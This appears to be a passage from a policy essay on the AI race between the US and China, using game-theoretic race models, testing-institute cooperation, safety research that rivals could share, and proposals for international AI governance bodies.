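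Access to their markets is the allies' best source of leverage. If the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea all refused to admit a frontier model until an independent body had tested it, American developers would have to choose between the test and several rich markets. The allies have not agreed to do this, and they have good reasons to hesitate. Washington could retaliate with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over Britain's digital tax. Companies could also release models in America first, leaving allied hospitals and banks to defend themselves with older models than their attackers might have.

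Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain use its expertise in a less confrontational way, by developing ways to verify what AI systems and their developers are doing. An institute from outside the two AI superpowers might be more acceptable as a technical referee, and much of the research does not require early access to any company's models. Using the results on American systems, however, would again require the developers to give the institute access.

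## What models of competition predict, and how the record compares

Supporters of a policy of dominance argue that a country that slows down will lose, or that only a country far ahead can be careful without falling behind. Critics argue that racing makes everyone drop precautions. Researchers have turned these claims into small mathematical models, which show what assumptions each conclusion needs but cannot establish what the US or China will do.

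### The race to the precipice

Later papers keep returning to a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
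- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is "enmity". At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The two effects balance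 at *s* = µ/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, ∆. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to set its own safety at *s* − ∆, and would then succeed with that probability. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. The leader can raise its safety until these two amounts are equal, at *s* = ∆/*e*.

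The disaster risks below come from the formulas with µ set to 1, so the widest possible gap in capability counts for as much as dropping all precautions. They are illustrations, not estimates of the danger from real AI.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
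| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. A higher µ, which means that skill matters more relative to recklessness, lowers the risk in every case. More teams usually raise the risk, but when µ is high and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can lower it because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

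The model has mixed implications for a policy of dominance. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and a government that treats a rival's success as a defeat increases it. But keeping advanced chips from rivals may reduce the number of serious competitors, which usually makes the race safer.

The result depends on strong assumptions: teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to one another, all feel the same enmity, and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that, in the model, a disaster also hurts every competitor equally.

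### Two countries and two beliefs about winning

In a smaller game that isolates the role of trust, two countries each decide whether to develop AI cautiously or race. All the numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| Payoff to a country that is | if the other is cautious | if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | 4 | 0 |
| racing | 3 | 2 |

A country that races alone gets ahead but faces the risks of its own haste, so it does a little worse than if both countries had been cautious. Suppose mutual caution is worth 4 to each country, racing alone is worth 3, racing together is worth 2, and being cautious alone is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country is cautious, caution is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Caution is the better choice when *p* is above 2/3. Two governments that both prefer mutual caution will still race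 if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to be cautious.

Suppose both governments believe the winner takes everything, so the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5. Racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from not racing, whatever the value of *p*. Each country therefore races even if it is certain the other will not, and both end up with 2 instead of the 4 they could have had if neither had raced.

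The two games differ in only one number, which represents a belief about what winning brings. Trump expressed the winner-takes-all belief when he said "Whoever wins SI wins". Some heads of AI companies have described the other game. When asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so", as quoted in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Dario Amodei agreed, but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

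Inspection can partly replace trust. Suppose the reward is still 5, but inspectors catch a secret racer in time in half of all cases, and the other country then races as well. Racing against a cautious country now yields the average of 5 and 2, or 3.5, and being cautious against a racer yields the average of 0 and 2, or 1. If the other country is cautious with probability *p*, caution is worth 1 + 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + 1.5*p*, so caution is again the better choice once *p* exceeds 2/3.

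In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for firms that can watch each other and stop permanently. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing. If a firm has little trust that its rival is rational enough ever to stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. Faster news does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

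These results seem to contradict the 2013 finding that information is dangerous. Armstrong's teams can respond to what they learn only by choosing how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves. Real governments and developers can respond too, so the newer result is probably the better guide for them.

### Does a secure lead leave room for caution?

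There is a respectable argument that dominance serves safety, because a country two years ahead of its rival can spend three months testing a model without losing its lead, while a country only three months ahead cannot. The formula *s* = ∆/*e* is a version of this argument. At an enmity (*e*) of 0.8, a leader with a lead (∆) of 0.2 chooses a safety level (*s*) of only 0.25, and increasing the lead to 0.6 raises the safety level to 0.75.

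*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In one equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses, purely to protect its own profits, until either the research or its rival catches up.

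One reply is that pursuing a lead can increase enmity. If a country doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but enmity also doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8, its safety level stays at 0.5.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting, which is normally high when a mistake would be costly. The players then race however large the shared catastrophe is, which challenges the common intuition that a large enough catastrophe would deter them. If the model is right, a country trying to build a secure lead has to pass through the most dangerous part of the race first.

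The lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it to be more cautious. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that a government, usually the American one, should try to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) before anyone else. People who hold this view want to slow down their competitors and avoid rules that slow their own developers. A government that always avoids such rules will never use its lead for caution. Trump's worry about falling behind China likewise doesn't settle what the US should do when it is ahead.

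*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing faces severe problems even for a country that cares only about its own interests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The argument from a secure lead still seems right on one point, that developers without a lead find caution hard to sustain. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic's proposals allow it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous level of capability without those safeguards.

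### Racing and pacing since January 2025

The simplest prediction is that a policy of dominance makes everyone less careful, and the record only partly supports it. Trump immediately removed the reporting requirement for American developers. But OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers better access to their safeguards in 2025 than in 2024. The companies' own interests seem to have mattered more than the new policy.

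The level of danger is a better explanation. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and only pacing is when the risk is high. Both are possible in between. As an illustration, suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 6% if both keep pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off pacing once that risk exceeds 4% a year. Each may still be tempted to race alone, so a shared preference for pacing doesn't guarantee that they will pace.

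Events in 2026 moved in the predicted direction. The US government asked for early access to models after Mythos's capabilities became clear, and the heads of several developers called for a slower pace after AI agents attacked Hugging Face. But people often respond to alarming news whether or not they are thinking strategically, and the companies kept releasing more capable models that autumn.

There is little evidence on the effect of leads. Kyle Chan suggests that confidence in the American lead gave Trump room to approve talks with China, which fits the argument for a secure lead. The June order on early access fits it poorly, because new hacking abilities prompted the order rather than a growing lead. The US–China incident channel does not test the two-country game, since neither government promised to slow down.

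Uncertainty about danger may be the largest obstacle to pacing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know exactly where safe development ends. Mengesha describes climate cooperation experiments in which people had to invest together to avoid a catastrophe. When they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold was or what crossing it would do, cooperation collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate. Governments face similar uncertainty with AI, since the Call for Control leaves its thresholds undefined and the US–China agreement doesn't define incidents.

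### What a second tester adds

Dominance could also affect safety by changing how many people look for faults. Suppose, again for illustration, that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that one testing institute has a 60% chance of finding it and another has a 70% chance. If the institutes work independently, the chance that both miss the flaw is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. Without the weaker tester, the chance of missing it rises to 30%.

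Two institutes that use the same methods will tend to miss the same flaws. If the stronger one finds 70% of the flaws and the weaker one finds only a fifth of the rest, together they find 76% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2). If the weaker one finds none of the rest, the total stays at 70%, and the second test only confirms flaws already found.

Common methods make the Network's test results easier to compare but can lead testers to overlook the same flaws. The institutes would probably gain most by agreeing on how to score and report their tests while each keeping its own ways of attacking a model. The British and American institutes did roughly that in 2024.

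The published record doesn't show how much the testers' findings overlapped. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers in September 2026, it gave up some chance of finding flaws before release, but outsiders can't tell whether that chance was closer to 18 percentage points or to zero. Weighing that loss against the risk of a leak requires estimating how likely a leak is and how much harm it would do.

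### Safety work that rivals can share

Some cooperation is much less risky than handing over a model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of joint safety research between rivals. The work may make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give a rival an opening for sabotage.

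They then judge four areas of research by these risks:

- Verification means checking a claim that a country or company has made, for example about how much computing power it used. It seldom makes models more capable. Inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, though, and a rival could hide a back door in jointly built tools and use it to fake compliance. Building the tools in public and paying people to find faults would make that harder.
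- Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly write down what everybody already knows. The main danger is political, because countries and companies bend standards to their own advantage.
- Infrastructure includes computing power and general software for research. A rival could use much of it to build more capable models. Testing frameworks such as Britain's Inspect probably don't expose national secrets.
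- Evaluations can reveal a great deal, above all tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against trying the harder two. They also give an example of a leader helping its rival out of self-interest. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

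American policy towards China has followed this division fairly closely. The agenda includes incident alerts and testing practices but not joint tests of unreleased models. The paper is about rivals, so it gives no reason to expect the September request to withhold models from Britain, an ally that had jointly tested unreleased models with Washington for two years.

### An agency, an alliance or a forum

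Several researchers have proposed institutions that would change what countries gain from racing. Belfield proposed three in 2024. An International AI Agency would grow out of the Network and the AI summits, and would check that countries regulate frontier AI properly, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear programmes. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries certified by the agency could import the most advanced chips. The third proposal is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies could carry out the largest training runs.

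In the two-country game, the chips agreement would lower the reward for racing alone, because a country that broke the rules would lose its supply. This is plausible because few companies make the chips and the machines used to produce them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many stages of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. The threat of losing supply works much less well against the United States, which controls much of what others need but would still have to accept inspection of its own developers.

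Other proposals differ mainly over China's role. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* focuses on a coalition of democratic countries, including the United States, building AGI together. That would reduce the number of teams but might increase enmity between the coalition and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts dangerous AI development and restricts the scale of training. Verification is central to their proposed agreement because the parties do not trust each other.

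OpenAI offered its own ideas three times in 2026. On 13 May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). He compared the body to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking CAISI with similar institutes in other countries (TASS's *OpenAI discusses creation of global AI governance body with US, China*).

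In July, Sam Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" in the Financial Times (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules. He thought it could guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing".

OpenAI's September proposal was more detailed but less demanding. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, testing institutes would develop common benchmarks, severity levels for incidents, and ways to measure how far AI systems can improve themselves. The standards would not automatically lead to licences or compulsory review before release. OpenAI suggested using existing networks of countries such as India, Japan and Britain. NDTV Profit does not list China among these countries.

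The September version would be the easiest for the Trump administration to accept, because the United States would lead it and it would not regulate anyone. It is also close to what the Network already does. Altman's forum is more like the Action Plan's alliance, since in both a country gets American technology by accepting rules made under American leadership. OpenAI would sell some of that technology, so it has a commercial interest in the arrangement as well as a safety interest.

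### Where the models are silent

Every player in the race models is a competitor with some capability of its own, so none of them represents a country like Britain, which tests frontier AI systems but depends on foreign companies to build them. The race models therefore can't predict whether a leader will share its systems with an ally's testers, which was the main question in the 2026 access dispute, or whether allies will form their own coalitions.

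The models also treat each country or company as a single player with one aim. But in June 2026, American cyber agencies joined allies in a warning about AI while the Commerce Department's controls kept Anthropic's newest models offline. A government that only wanted to win would be unlikely to block one of its own leading companies.

The disasters in these models end the game for everybody, but those of 2026 did not. After OpenAI's breach in Australia, for example, governments and developers carried on with more information than before. Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies and governments would respond together when prevention fails. He proposes a public registry in which developers, infrastructure operators and agencies file their plans for specific emergencies in advance, so that each knows what the others intend to do.
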